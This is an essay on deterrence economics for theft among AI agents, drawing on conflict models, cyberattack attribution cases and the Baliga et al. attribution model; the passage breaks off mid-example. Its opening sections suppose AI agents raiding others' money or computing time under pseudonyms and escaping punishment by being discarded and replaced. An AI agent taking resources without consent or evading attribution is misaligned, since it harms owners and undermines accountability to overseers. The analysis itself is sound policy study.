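# Deterring theft among AI agents when attacks are fast and the culprit is hard to identify

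## How a threat of punishment protects property, and what speed and anonymity do to it

Deterrence prevents an act by making anyone considering it expect to lose by it. Most property depends on it to some degree. A thief with an angle grinder can soon cut through a bicycle lock, and goods on a market stall have no lock at all, yet most bicycles and market goods stay where their owners put them, partly because a thief risks arrest. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. The thief might well succeed, but expects a penalty afterwards that outweighs the gain. The lock works by denial, which means making theft unlikely to succeed or not worth the effort. A raid is any attempt to take or use another's resources without consent, such as a bicycle or an hour of computing time on somebody else's servers. Retaliation is the harm that the victim, or someone acting for it, imposes on a suspected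 raider after the raid.

How far punishment protects property is now a practical question for AI agents. These are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks with little supervision for an operator, the person or organisation that deploys them. An agent can hold digital money, place orders and rent computing power, so it has things worth stealing and some means of stealing. Speed and anonymity both weaken the fear of punishment in this setting. A theft between programs can finish in seconds or less, before any person notices. The thief can also act under a pseudonym, a persistent name or address that nobody has tied to a known person or organisation, so the victim may never learn whom to punish. Speed and anonymity often occur together, but they weaken different parts of the protection that punishment gives.

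### Producing and taking

Most of economics takes secure property for granted, but the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto divided human effort between producing goods and "the appropriation of goods produced by others". Jack Hirshleifer, who did much to turn that remark into a field of research, quotes it at the opening of his collected papers. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, he says that each way of making a living has its own technology, with one set of techniques for tilling land and another for capturing it and holding it against intruders. Production and exchange add to total wealth, while predation transfers wealth and uses some of it up in the struggle.

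The standard model of this choice goes by the name of guns versus butter. In the version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out, two parties each start with R units of a resource and divide it between arms and useful production. They then fight over everything they have jointly produced. If their arms are G1 and G2, the first party wins with probability

G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m),

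where m measures how strongly extra arms tilt the odds. In equilibrium each side puts the fraction m/(m + 1) of its resource into arms and can expect R/(m + 1) in return. With m = 1, half of everything goes into weapons, and since both sides arm equally neither gets any advantage from it. Both would do better unarmed. But against an unarmed neighbour the smallest quantity of guns captures nearly everything, so in a single encounter an agreement to disarm falls apart at once. The waste can be large: Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue that the costs of conflict considerably exceed the usual estimates of deadweight costs, the losses economists ordinarily count when taxes or monopoly prices discourage trade.

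Agents can avoid open fighting even without property rights. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that this is possible even when two agents meet only once, though one may dominate the other. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) examines when an order without a ruler can last. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares*, distinguished weapons from fortifications, which the guns-and-butter model lumps together. When owners can build fortifications instead of weapons, there can be an equilibrium in which nobody builds weapons and every claim to property is fully secure.

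A later paper gives a formula for that security. Suppose an owner spends effort d on defence and a challenger spends effort c on attack. In Grossman, in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, the owner then keeps the share

d / (d + θc),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how effective attack is relative to defence. When two identical agents choose their efforts at the same moment, each attacks exactly as much as it defends, and each holds on to the share 1/(1 + θ) of what it started with. At θ = ½ that is two thirds. The value of the property makes no difference to the share, since a richer prize also makes production more rewarding.

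This result implies that everybody steals a little, all the time, but in reality most people leave most property alone. Grossman acknowledges this mismatch and offers four ways to repair the model. Challenging a claim might carry a fixed cost. Institutions such as legal title might add to the owner's own defence. The parties might deal with each other repeatedly. Or the owner might build its defences first, where the challenger can see them, and make them strong enough that an attack is not worthwhile.

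Fear of punishment can be modeled as part of the fixed cost of raiding. A raider who expects to lose 18 units to later retaliation is in the same position as one who must spend 18 units to start a raid, provided the retaliation does not grow with the size of the theft. It can also come from repeated dealings, which *A Model of the Origins of Basic Property Rights* (Muthoo, 2002) analyzes. Its two players first decide how much to work, then each sees what the other has produced and chooses whether to fight for it. In a single round, a player holds back only if the expected gain (its chance of winning times the other's output) is no larger than the expected loss (the other's chance of winning times its own output). If the rounds repeat forever, both players can keep respecting each other's property without outside enforcement, as long as they care enough about future peace to forgo a theft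 today. Anonymous agents would also need attribution, the step of establishing who is responsible for a raid. Muthoo's model does not need it because with two players the victim always knows who did it.

### The deterrence condition

Let G be the gain from a raid and L the raider's loss if punishment follows. Write q1 for the chance of punishment after raiding and q0 for the chance of punishment without having raided. Raiding is worth G − q1L on average, and abstaining is worth −q0L. The threat works when abstaining is worth more, which is to say when

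G < (q1 − q0)L.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty: the loss from punishment, multiplied by how much raiding raises the chance of it.

People tend to forget q0. It is above zero whenever victims punish the innocent, either through a false alarm, when no raid took place, or through misidentification, when a raid did happen and the victim blames the wrong party. An agent that will probably take the blame anyway has less reason to stay honest. A victim who hits out more readily therefore does not automatically deter more, because the readiness can push up both chances together. (With several suspects, q0 depends on how the victim spreads its blame among them, and that takes a fuller model.)

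The other chance, q1, is the product of three probabilities: that somebody detects the raid, that the victim then attributes it correctly, and that, given correct attribution, the victim or its ally is willing and able to retaliate. Retaliation is not assured, because by then the loss has already happened, retaliating takes money or effort, and much of the benefit goes to other owners whom the next raider will leave alone. If any one of the three probabilities is low, q1 is low too, however high the others are.

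The condition also assumes that whoever decides on the raid takes the penalty into account. With an AI agent, the operator who assigned the task may make that decision, or the agent may partly make it in its own planning. Even a large penalty will not deter the raid if the operator never bears it and the agent does not consider it when planning.

### A worked illustration

A hypothetical example shows how much protection an honest owner can lose when culprits become harder to identify. Let L = 50 and q0 = 0. Victims detect a raid with probability 0.8 and retaliate with probability 0.9 once they have correctly identified the culprit. If they identify the culprit in half of the raids they detect, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 50 = 18. If they identify the culprit in only one in five, it is 7.2.

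The owner has 100 units of effort. It spends g on guarding and produces 100 − g. A raid takes the share 20/(20 + g) of that output, which is Grossman's formula with the attacker's effective effort held at 20. The owner guards first, and the raider looks at the guard and decides. So the raider stands to gain

G = (100 − g) × 20/(20 + g),

and guarding lowers this twice over, by shrinking the share that a raid takes and by leaving less to take.

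With an expected penalty of 18, the owner needs a guard of about 43 to bring G down to 18. It then produces 57 and keeps all of it. With an expected penalty of 7.2, deterring the raid requires a guard of 68, which leaves the owner with 32. The owner does better by accepting the raid. Its best guard is then 29, which lets it produce 71. The raider takes 29 of that, and the owner keeps 42.

| Chance of correct attribution | Expected penalty | Guard needed to deter | Kept if the owner deters | Kept if it tolerates raids |
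|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 36 | 23 | 77 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 43 | 57 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 10.8 | 58 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 68 | 32 | 42 |

The switch comes at an attribution chance of about 0.3. Above it, punishment and guarding work together, and each improvement in attribution lets the owner move effort from guarding back to production. Below it, the threat of punishment no longer changes what anyone does, and the owner guards only to limit the damage from raids. If attribution stays at 0.2, even perfect detection and certain retaliation would raise the expected penalty only to 10, short of the 10.8 at which deterrence becomes worthwhile. Punishing agents that never raided also weakens deterrence. If attribution is 0.5 but those agents have a 16 percent chance of being punished, the expected penalty is again (0.36 − 0.16) × 50 = 10.

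Owners also choose to live with theft in *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995), which models a family line with property facing a potential predator over many generations. The owners tolerate predation while the predator is still relatively poor. As their property becomes less secure, later generations do better by fortifying until attack no longer pays. Those generations are safe, but they build up productive capital more slowly than the ones that tolerated predation. In the illustration, output is likewise higher under tolerated raids (71) than under successful deterrence (57). This doesn't justify theft, since the owner ends up with 42 under raids instead of 57, and the figures leave out whatever the raider spends on raiding.

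Stronger attack has much the same effect as weaker punishment. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) models states that arm against each other, and shows that the only possible outcome changes from peace to war as the advantage shifts from extreme defense to extreme offense. Welfare falls well before war breaks out, because the states must put more of their resources into arms to keep deterring each other. Similarly, the owner who raises the guard from 23 to 58 puts more resources into deterrence even though nobody steals anything.

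Assuming one raider and one owner is a simplification. In Grossman's *Producers and Predators* (1998), people choose whether to be predators or producers. The ratio of predators to producers depends on the technology of predation and, fundamentally, on whether producers make decisions about guarding individually or collectively.

### Four durations

Speed matters because it affects the order of events, although the deterrence condition doesn't include time. Four durations determine that order: how long the raid takes, how long until someone notices it, how long it then takes to establish who is responsible, and how long a response needs to take effect.

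A defender can interrupt a raid only if detection and response together take less time than the raid. If a burglar needs ten minutes, an alarm that sounds after one minute and a guard who arrives five minutes later are fast enough to stop the theft. But if a program can empty an account in two seconds, a monitor that needs one second to detect the theft and three more to block the transfer is too slow. The defender doesn't need to identify the attacker, since a bank can stop a payment without knowing who ordered it. Interruption is a form of denial because it makes the raid fail.

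After a raid, the owner may still be able to recover the loot until the raider moves it out of reach, which can happen long after the theft. Money held by an institution willing to freeze it can be recovered weeks later. A copied file cannot be recovered in any useful sense, because the raider still has the copy, and computing time is gone once the raider has used it. To recover the loot, the owner has to know where it is, which is often easier than knowing who took it.

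If the loot is out of reach, the only remaining option is punishment. Punishment needs detection, attribution and a response, but none of these has to happen during the raid. An investigation can take six months over a theft that took two seconds, provided that the raider still exists at the end and still has something to lose. Speed alone rules out interrupting the theft, but a two-second theft by a known party with assets is about as punishable afterwards as a two-hour one. When fast thefts go unpunished, the cause has to lie in one of the factors of q1 (nobody noticed, nobody could name the thief, or nobody was willing to act) or in a small L.

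Delay itself also weakens deterrence. In Muthoo's model, players respect property only if they give enough weight to the future, and a raider who gives it less weight will be less deterred by a late punishment. If a raider discounts losses by 5 percent for each month of delay, an expected penalty of 18 counts for about 13 when the response arrives after six months, and for less than 10 after a year. In the illustration, a penalty that counts for 13 still makes deterrence worthwhile, but one that counts for less than 10 does not.

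The three protections fit into one inequality. If b is the chance of interrupting the raid and v the average share of the loot that the owner recovers from a completed one, the raider abstains when

(1 − b)(1 − v)G < (q1 − q0)L.

Interruption and recovery reduce the raider's gain on the left side, while punishment raises the expected penalty on the right. Either can substitute for the other, which matters most when attribution is poor. In the earlier example, the expected penalty was 7.2, the owner had a guard of 29, and the raider stood to take 29. If this owner could recover a little over three quarters of its losses on average, the raider's remaining gain would drop below 7.2 and raiding would no longer be worthwhile. The owner would then keep its whole output of 71, even if it got no better at identifying thieves.

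### Raiders with little to lose

So far L has been fixed at 50. A victim that seldom finds the culprit might try to compensate with harsher punishment. At an attribution chance of 0.2, raising L to 125 restores the expected penalty to 18, but only if the raider has 125 to lose.

Suppose the most that anyone can take from a raider is some amount M. Because q1 and q0 both lie between 0 and 1, the expected penalty can never exceed M, so even certain punishment would not deter a raid that gains more than M. The same problem arises with human defendants who have no assets worth seizing, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. The usual answer is prison, which takes away their freedom instead.

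A software agent may have nothing comparable to lose. If its operator can discard it and start another copy, punishment takes only what was attached to that copy, perhaps its account balance and the reputation of its name, which is worth very little where new names are easy to get. If the total loss is 5, the expected penalty is only 5 even with perfect detection, perfect attribution and certain retaliation. The owner in the illustration would then need a guard of 76 to deter theft, which would leave it with 24, so it will accept the raids and keep 42.

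Speed also weakens deterrence because a fast raider can complete many thefts before the first response arrives. The gains add up, but the raider may be punished only once. If punishment can impose a loss of at most 50, a single theft worth 6 is easy to deter, but ten such thefts in the same minute bring in 60, which is more than the maximum punishment.

However, the limit on the penalty depends on who is punished, and that need not be the agent. An operator usually has far more to lose than a single copy of its software, including money and a legal identity that it cannot discard. Punishing the operator requires identifying the agent and then tracing it to whoever deployed it, and the second step will often be harder. It can be worth attempting even when it will probably fail. A one-in-five chance of the operator losing 50 is an expected penalty of 10, twice the penalty of destroying the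 agent with certainty.

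## State cyberattacks and the dispute over whether they can be deterred

States have spied on and sabotaged each other through computer networks for decades, and strategists have long disagreed about whether the threat of retaliation can stop them. A network intrusion is harder to trace than a missile because it usually comes through other people's machines and may leave evidence that points to somebody else. Yet states ought to be easier to punish than most thieves, because they have a great deal to lose and cannot discard their identity. When deterrence fails against a state, it is more likely because the victim did not detect the attack, could not identify the attacker, or was unwilling or unable to respond.

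### Wrong suspects: Iraq, North Korea and faulty parts

In February 1998 intruders took control of at least eleven unclassified systems at the US Department of Defense, in a case that officials named Solar Sunrise. The timing alarmed officials because Iraq had shut out weapons inspectors and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. Investigators traced the intruders to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq, according to the National Security Archive (2023). The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a genuine cyber war, perhaps by Iraq, as reported in *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* in The Irish Times. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, according to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*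 (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). After about three weeks investigators identified the culprits as two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and their mentor, an Israeli teenager named Ehud Tenenbaum.

Iraq was never more than a suspect, and the press named others. The Independent's *Hacker breaks into Pentagon computer* listed mischievous teenagers first, ahead of Saddam Hussein, Hamas and the Cali drug cartel. But a network address and a motive were enough to start a response.

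Whoever attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, wanted investigators to blame somebody else. Around the opening ceremony on 9 February, malware shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, which stopped visitors from printing their tickets, according to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, from Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, reports that within days researchers had found features in the code they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea. On 14 February, Recorded Future warned in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) that this mixture might be a false flag.

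The most specific clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Programs built with Microsoft's tools carry a block of data, the Rich header, that records which tools produced them. The header in the Olympic malware matched Lazarus samples but did not fit the rest of the program, and Securelist concluded that the malware's makers had copied it deliberately. Baliga and colleagues report that US officials said the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had carried out the attack and used North Korean internet addresses to deflect suspicion.

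Exposing the forgery cleared North Korea but did not establish who was guilty. Kaspersky, in *The Olympic False Flag*, still called attribution an open question, although some of the attackers' habits resembled those of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. The formal accusation came in October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack. The US Department of Justice announced the indictment of six GRU officers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed the GRU with high confidence, as Silicon UK reported in *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*. The response to Russia was limited to these criminal charges, and the officers lived in Russia. No evidence has emerged that any government came close to retaliating against North Korea.

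Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz for more than a year without Iran knowing it was under attack. Baliga and colleagues recount that the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. European security researchers eventually found the worm because it had spread to computers around the world, although its makers had set it to do damage only in conditions that matched Natanz. Until then, Iran knew of no foreign attacker to retaliate against. Even afterwards, it did not immediately accuse anyone in public, though the presumed attackers were the United States and Israel.

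The Olympic forgery was potentially worse for deterrence than an honest mistake. It made Russia less likely to be punished and North Korea more likely, so both had less reason to abstain from attacks.

### Can retaliation deter a state?

In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was sceptical that cyberattacks can be deterred. Even a victim who knows the culprit may be unable to hurt it predictably. A cyberattack exploits flaws in the target's systems, so the retaliator cannot be sure beforehand what it will break and may struggle to find out afterwards. Repeating the punishment is harder still, because each attack shows the target which flaws to fix. Some attackers also have few computers worth attacking.

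States can also retaliate against cyberattacks by non-digital means. In 2011 the Obama administration reserved the right to respond by diplomatic, economic or military means. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. Baliga and colleagues describe this as apparently the first direct use of military force by a state against a cyber threat. Bombs and sanctions avoid Libicki's problem with software flaws but risk escalation. When North Korean hackers broke into Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States found no comparable target in North Korea. It publicly blamed the North Korean government and imposed largely symbolic sanctions. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, argue that a suitable response must be painful, proportionate and legitimate without escalating the conflict, but few responses meet all these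 conditions.

Libicki also doubted that victims could reliably identify the attacker. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree, rather than a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They distinguished between how an attack worked, what kind of operation lay behind it, and who was responsible and why. Investigators can be confident about one of these and unsure about another, depending on their skill, resources and time. In Solar Sunrise, investigators understood the software flaw before they knew who was using it. How much certainty a government needs depends on its planned response, since an air strike calls for better evidence than a diplomatic protest.

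One objection to this optimism is that attackers can use false flags to implicate someone else. After the Olympic attack, Reuters reported a Kaspersky researcher's comment that attribution was "getting impossible" (*Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*). But the evidence in that case, at first inconclusive, became strong enough for an indictment. Baliga and colleagues object instead that Rid and Buchanan concentrate on technical evidence and leave out strategy. How much a victim suspects one state also depends on how aggressive it believes the others to be.

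Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that large attacks are easier to attribute than small ones. A serious attack on a well-defended target needs more reconnaissance, people and preparation, all of which create chances to make a revealing mistake. The victim also has more reason to pay for a long investigation and to retaliate afterwards. Stuxnet, an elaborate attack on a valuable target, did go unnoticed for over a year, but once researchers had found it, its narrow aim at Natanz helped to limit the list of suspects. Iran still had to work out how to respond to them.

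If Lindsay is right, deterrence offers much less protection against small attacks. Edwards and colleagues summarise his conclusion as saying that deterrence suits high-value targets and defence is the wiser investment for the rest. An attacker who knows this can steal many times while keeping each theft too small to justify a serious investigation.

Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), replied to the sceptics that punishment is only one of four things that can dissuade an attacker, along with denial, entanglement and norms. Entanglement means that the attack would also hurt the attacker, as China would be hurt if it crippled the American economy, to which it sells goods. Denial and entanglement work even if nobody identifies the attacker, but norms need some attribution because they work through the damage to a state's reputation when it breaks them. Entanglement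 also depends on ties that some attackers lack. North Korea, for example, has much less to lose than China from disruption of the world economy. There is some evidence that reputation matters. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a reported fall in Chinese economic espionage against American companies might reflect China's fear of exposure, though they offer this only as a possible example.

In *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued against basing cyber strategy on deterrence. Deterrence succeeds when the other side does nothing, they argued, but networked states are in constant contact and find easy opportunities every day, most of them far below the level of an armed attack. A state that waits to be hit and then threatens punishment leaves the initiative to its opponents. They proposed that states instead operate continuously,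 disrupting opponents' operations and closing openings as they appear. US Cyber Command adopted a similar approach, called persistent engagement, in 2018. Critics object that an opponent may mistake such disruption for preparation for war. Fischerkeller and Harknett later replied that rivals learn through repeated contact which actions stay within tolerable limits. That reply assumes that rivals recognise each other, which is doubtful when an intruder may be a few teenagers rather than a rival state.

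These positions conflict less than they appear to because they concern different attacks. Lindsay's argument is most persuasive for attacks serious enough to provoke a major response, while Fischerkeller and Harknett's is most persuasive for the steady espionage and theft below that level. Theft between software agents would mostly resemble this lower-level activity. But constant engagement is a poor model for responding to it, because private victims generally have neither a standing force nor the legal authority to counterattack.

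### The Blame Game

A victim may do best to keep quiet even when it knows exactly who attacked it. Edwards and colleagues analyse this choice in a model they call the Blame Game, which has one attacker and one victim. The attacker is either vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, or invulnerable, perhaps because nobody can trace the attack or because the victim has no suitable response. An informed victim knows which type of attacker it faces, while an uninformed victim believes the attacker is vulnerable with probability v. The attacker knows its own type but not the victim's, and believes the victim is informed with probability k.

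The attacker moves first. If it attacks, it gains G, and the victim then decides whether to blame it. The damage already done does not affect this decision, because blame cannot undo it. Blaming a vulnerable attacker costs the attacker L and brings the victim a gain g, such as a stronger reputation. Blaming an invulnerable attacker leaves it unharmed and costs the victim C, in lost credibility or further retaliation. Silence costs the victim n, for instance through public anger. An uninformed victim should therefore blame when

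vg − (1 − v)C > −n,

or equivalently when

v > (C − n) / (g + C).

Suppose g is 4, C is 10 and n, the cost of silence, is 3. The victim should blame the attacker only if it thinks the attacker is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If public anger raises n to 8, the victim should blame the attacker if it thinks the chance that the attacker is vulnerable is above one in seven.

An informed victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. If the attacker is invulnerable, meaning that blame would not hurt it, the victim's best choice is to tolerate the attack when silence would harm the victim less than a futile accusation. Silence harms an informed victim at least as much as an uninformed one, because the public expects action against a known culprit. A futile accusation harms an informed victim no more than an uninformed one, because the informed victim has evidence. An uninformed victim should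 also tolerate an attack if its v is below the threshold.

Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria did not blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility under construction, and why Iran might have been right to stay silent about Stuxnet. After the 2016 hacking of the Democratic National Committee, by contrast, public pressure made it harder for the United States to stay silent, and it eventually blamed Russia, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would have much effect.

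An invulnerable attacker always attacks. A vulnerable one holds back if it expects to be blamed and its loss, L, would be larger than its gain, G. If an uninformed victim would be too unsure to blame anyone, the attacker risks blame only from an informed victim. It therefore attacks when k, its estimate of the chance that the victim is informed, is below G/L. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, it holds back only if it puts that chance above one in five.

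Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, and that deterrence requires reducing the attacker's gain (G) or increasing its loss (L). This is right for invulnerable attackers, since identifying a culprit doesn't help a victim that has no way to hurt it. But the conclusion fits poorly with their own results for vulnerable attackers. When L is larger than G, a victim that becomes confident in its attribution, and is known to be confident, can stop an attack it would otherwise have tolerated.

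The threshold for blame also depends on what the victim believed before the attack. Invulnerable attackers always attack and vulnerable ones sometimes hold back, so an attack is evidence that the attacker is invulnerable. A victim who accounts for this will blame less readily than the formula implies. The model also has only one possible attacker, so it leaves out the problem of choosing between suspects, which Baliga and colleagues do model.

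### How fast intruders move and how long they stay hidden

Unlike the victim in the Blame Game, who knows that an attack has happened, real victims can take days or months to find out. Security companies publish yearly figures on this delay, each based on its own cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that its consultants investigated in 2025. Sophos's *Nowhere, man* (2026) uses 661 selected cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84 percent of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries. CrowdStrike (2026) draws on what its analysts observed during 2025.

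| Interval measured | Figure | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to reaching another system, criminal groups | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
| Entry to handing access to a second group | 22 seconds (median), down from over 8 hours in 2022 | Mandiant |
| Entry to taking data out | 72 minutes in the fastest cases | Palo Alto Networks |
| Entry to detection, all cases | 14 days (median) | Mandiant |
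| Entry to detection, all cases | 3 days (median) | Sophos |
| Entry to detection, espionage | 122 days (median) | Mandiant |

The gap between 3 and 14 days partly reflects who the clients are. Sophos includes customers whose networks it was already monitoring, and their median was two days, compared with five for its other incident-response cases. The times also depend on attackers' choices as well as defenders' skill. In 44 percent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, who wanted to be paid. All the samples exclude intrusions that nobody noticed, so the typical intruder probably stays hidden for longer than the medians suggest. The companies also sell protection against fast attacks, which is a reason not to treat their record times as typical.

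Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike say AI is accelerating attacks, whereas Mandiant still traces the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and systemic failures. The 22-second figure is so low because criminals who break in now install the next group's tools during the initial infection instead of selling the access later. More recent attacks are also fast. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers its customers from July 2025 to June 2026, describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. None of these averages separates out intrusions that AI agents carry out themselves.

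Detection of data theft tends to come just too late. In the cases that Sophos examined, data left a little over three days after the attack began, and detection followed less than two hours after that. Sophos had no attribution for 84 percent of its data-theft cases, often because the thieves entered quietly, took what they wanted and left without identifying themselves. Late detection also makes attribution harder, because evidence is lost over time. Mandiant found that intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for an average of 393 days, while organisations typically keep their logs for 90, so such victims have usually deleted the record of how the intruder got in by the time they start looking for the culprit.

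## A model of retaliation when the culprit is uncertain

A victim that has noticed an attack may still have several suspects, and its choice of whom to punish affects how they all behave. Unlike the Blame Game, the model Baliga and colleagues published in 2020 allows any number of possible attackers, and the defender's suspicion of each one depends on what it expects the others to do.

### Players, evidence and payoffs

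The model has n potential attackers and one defender. With probability γ, one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. Otherwise nobody can attack. The defender sees only a signal s, which stands for everything it knows about a possible attack, such as which systems were affected, which servers were involved and what the malicious code looks like. An attack by suspect i produces signal s with probability πᵢ(s). If nobody attacks, the same signal appears with probability π₀(s). One possible signal is that everything looks normal, and the defender never retaliates after seeing it.

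An attacker gains xᵢ from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates, so xᵢ measures the gain relative to the harm of being punished. The defender loses K when it is attacked. If it retaliates against the guilty party, it regains yᵢ, which might come from disrupting the attack, building a reputation for hitting back or satisfying a desire for revenge. If it retaliates against an innocent party, it loses 1, for a net payoff from retaliating of yᵢ − 1. Since yᵢ is always below 1, the defender never gains by punishing the innocent. Since yᵢ is also below K, the defender would always prefer not to be attacked.

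Let rᵢ(s) be the probability that the defender retaliates against suspect i after signal s. Attacker i then attacks when

xᵢ > Σₛ (πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)) × rᵢ(s).

The right-hand side adds up, over all the signals, how much an attack raises the attacker's own chance of punishment. This is the deterrence condition G < (q1 − q0)L, with L set to 1 and the chances of punishment broken down by the evidence that leads to them. The sum cannot exceed 1, so an attacker that stands to gain more than it could lose will attack no matter what the defender does.

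The defender works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If attacker j takes a share pⱼ of its opportunities, the defender's belief that i is guilty is

βᵢ(s) = γpᵢπᵢ(s) / [nπ₀(s) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼ(s) − π₀(s))].

The numerator is n times the chance that i attacked and left this evidence. The denominator is n times the chance of finding this evidence at all, whether from an attack by anyone or from a false alarm. The belief therefore combines the technical evidence with how often the defender expects each suspect to attack. The defender retaliates against i when

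βᵢ(s) > 1 − yᵢ.

If yᵢ is 1/4, the defender punishes suspect i only when it is more than 75 percent sure that i attacked. If yᵢ is below 1/2 for every suspect, the defender never punishes two suspects for one attack, because it cannot be more than 50 percent sure of each.

### How one aggressor gives cover to the others

Suppose two suspects, A and B, each take 30 percent of their opportunities to attack, and there are no false alarms. One piece of evidence, say a login from a certain network, turns up after 60 percent of B's attacks and 20 percent of A's. A defender that finds this evidence is 75 percent sure that B is guilty. If A starts taking 90 percent of its opportunities, the same evidence makes the defender only 50 percent sure. A defender that needs to be 70 percent sure would no longer retaliate against B, so B can attack more freely even though neither B nor the evidence has changed.

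The model's central result generalises this. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before in equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.) In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky gives the example of a country whose first instinct is always to retaliate against Russia and China, which lets North Korea and Iran attack with impunity. He sees the same problem when several firms pollute a river and the authorities punish only one.

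B may suffer more retaliation in total once A becomes aggressive, because there are more attacks that the defender could mistakenly blame on B. But B cannot prevent those mistakes by not attacking. Its decision depends only on how much its own attack would add to its risk of retaliation, and that amount has fallen.

Although the two can embolden each other, Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, so the same suspects could not settle into either a peaceful state or a violent one. Models of crime waves often have several equilibria, because more crime stretches the police and makes further crime safer. In this model, suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack relative to each other, so they cannot all become less suspect together. If B follows A and also takes 90 percent of its opportunities, the login again makes the defender 75 percent sure of B. The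 proof uses the same idea. If there were a second equilibrium with more attacks, some attacker's rate would have grown by the largest proportion. The defender would suspect that attacker at least as much as before after every signal, so the attacker would face at least as much retaliation and would have no reason to have increased its attacks.

Minor attackers therefore matter more than they seem to. When the evidence is equally good for all suspects, those with stronger motives attack more often, but they also attract more retaliation, so the gap is narrower than their motives alone would produce. A defender that blamed the worst offender for everything would leave the others free to attack without retaliation. If the defender becomes more willing to retaliate, all attackers attack less.

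### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues ask whether a defender with better evidence always faces fewer attacks. It depends on what the defender gets better at.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It detects attacks it used to miss and always identifies those attackers correctly | Fewer or the same | The guilty face more retaliation and nobody else does |
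| It stops noticing attacks that it could never pin on their authors firmly enough to respond | Fewer or the same | Those attacks no longer blur the evidence against other suspects |
| It has fewer false alarms | Fewer or the same | Each alarm becomes more believable |
| It detects more attacks by everyone, and is as good as before at telling attackers apart | Fewer or the same | Real attacks make up more of its alarms |
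| It detects more attacks whose authors are hard to identify | Possibly more | The new detections blur the evidence |
| It learns to separate stronger from weaker evidence where it already retaliates | Possibly more | The absence of the stronger evidence now counts in a suspect's favour |

These results assume that the attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. A secret improvement can only help.

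A defender could gain by noticing fewer attacks. The paper's example is Solar Sunrise, in which officials mistook an attack by teenagers for an Iraqi one. If fear of repeating that mistake made the United States reluctant to respond to a real Iraqi attack, the United States would deter Iraq better if it never detected attacks like the teenagers'. This holds only for punishment, because noticing a theft also makes interruption and recovery possible, and the loss K accounts for neither.

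The first counterexample shows how detecting more attacks can backfire. In this hypothetical case, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Israel has an opportunity to attack one third of the time, Saudi Arabia has one another third of the time, and neither has one in the remaining third. There are no false alarms. The table gives the chance of each signal after an attack.

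| Attack | Iran notices nothing | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| By Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| By Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Iran has a y of 1/4, so it needs to be more than 75 percent sure who attacked before it retaliates. An attack is worth 1 to Israel with probability 4/5 and 1/2 otherwise. It is worth 1 to Saudi Arabia with probability 1/2 and 1/4 otherwise.

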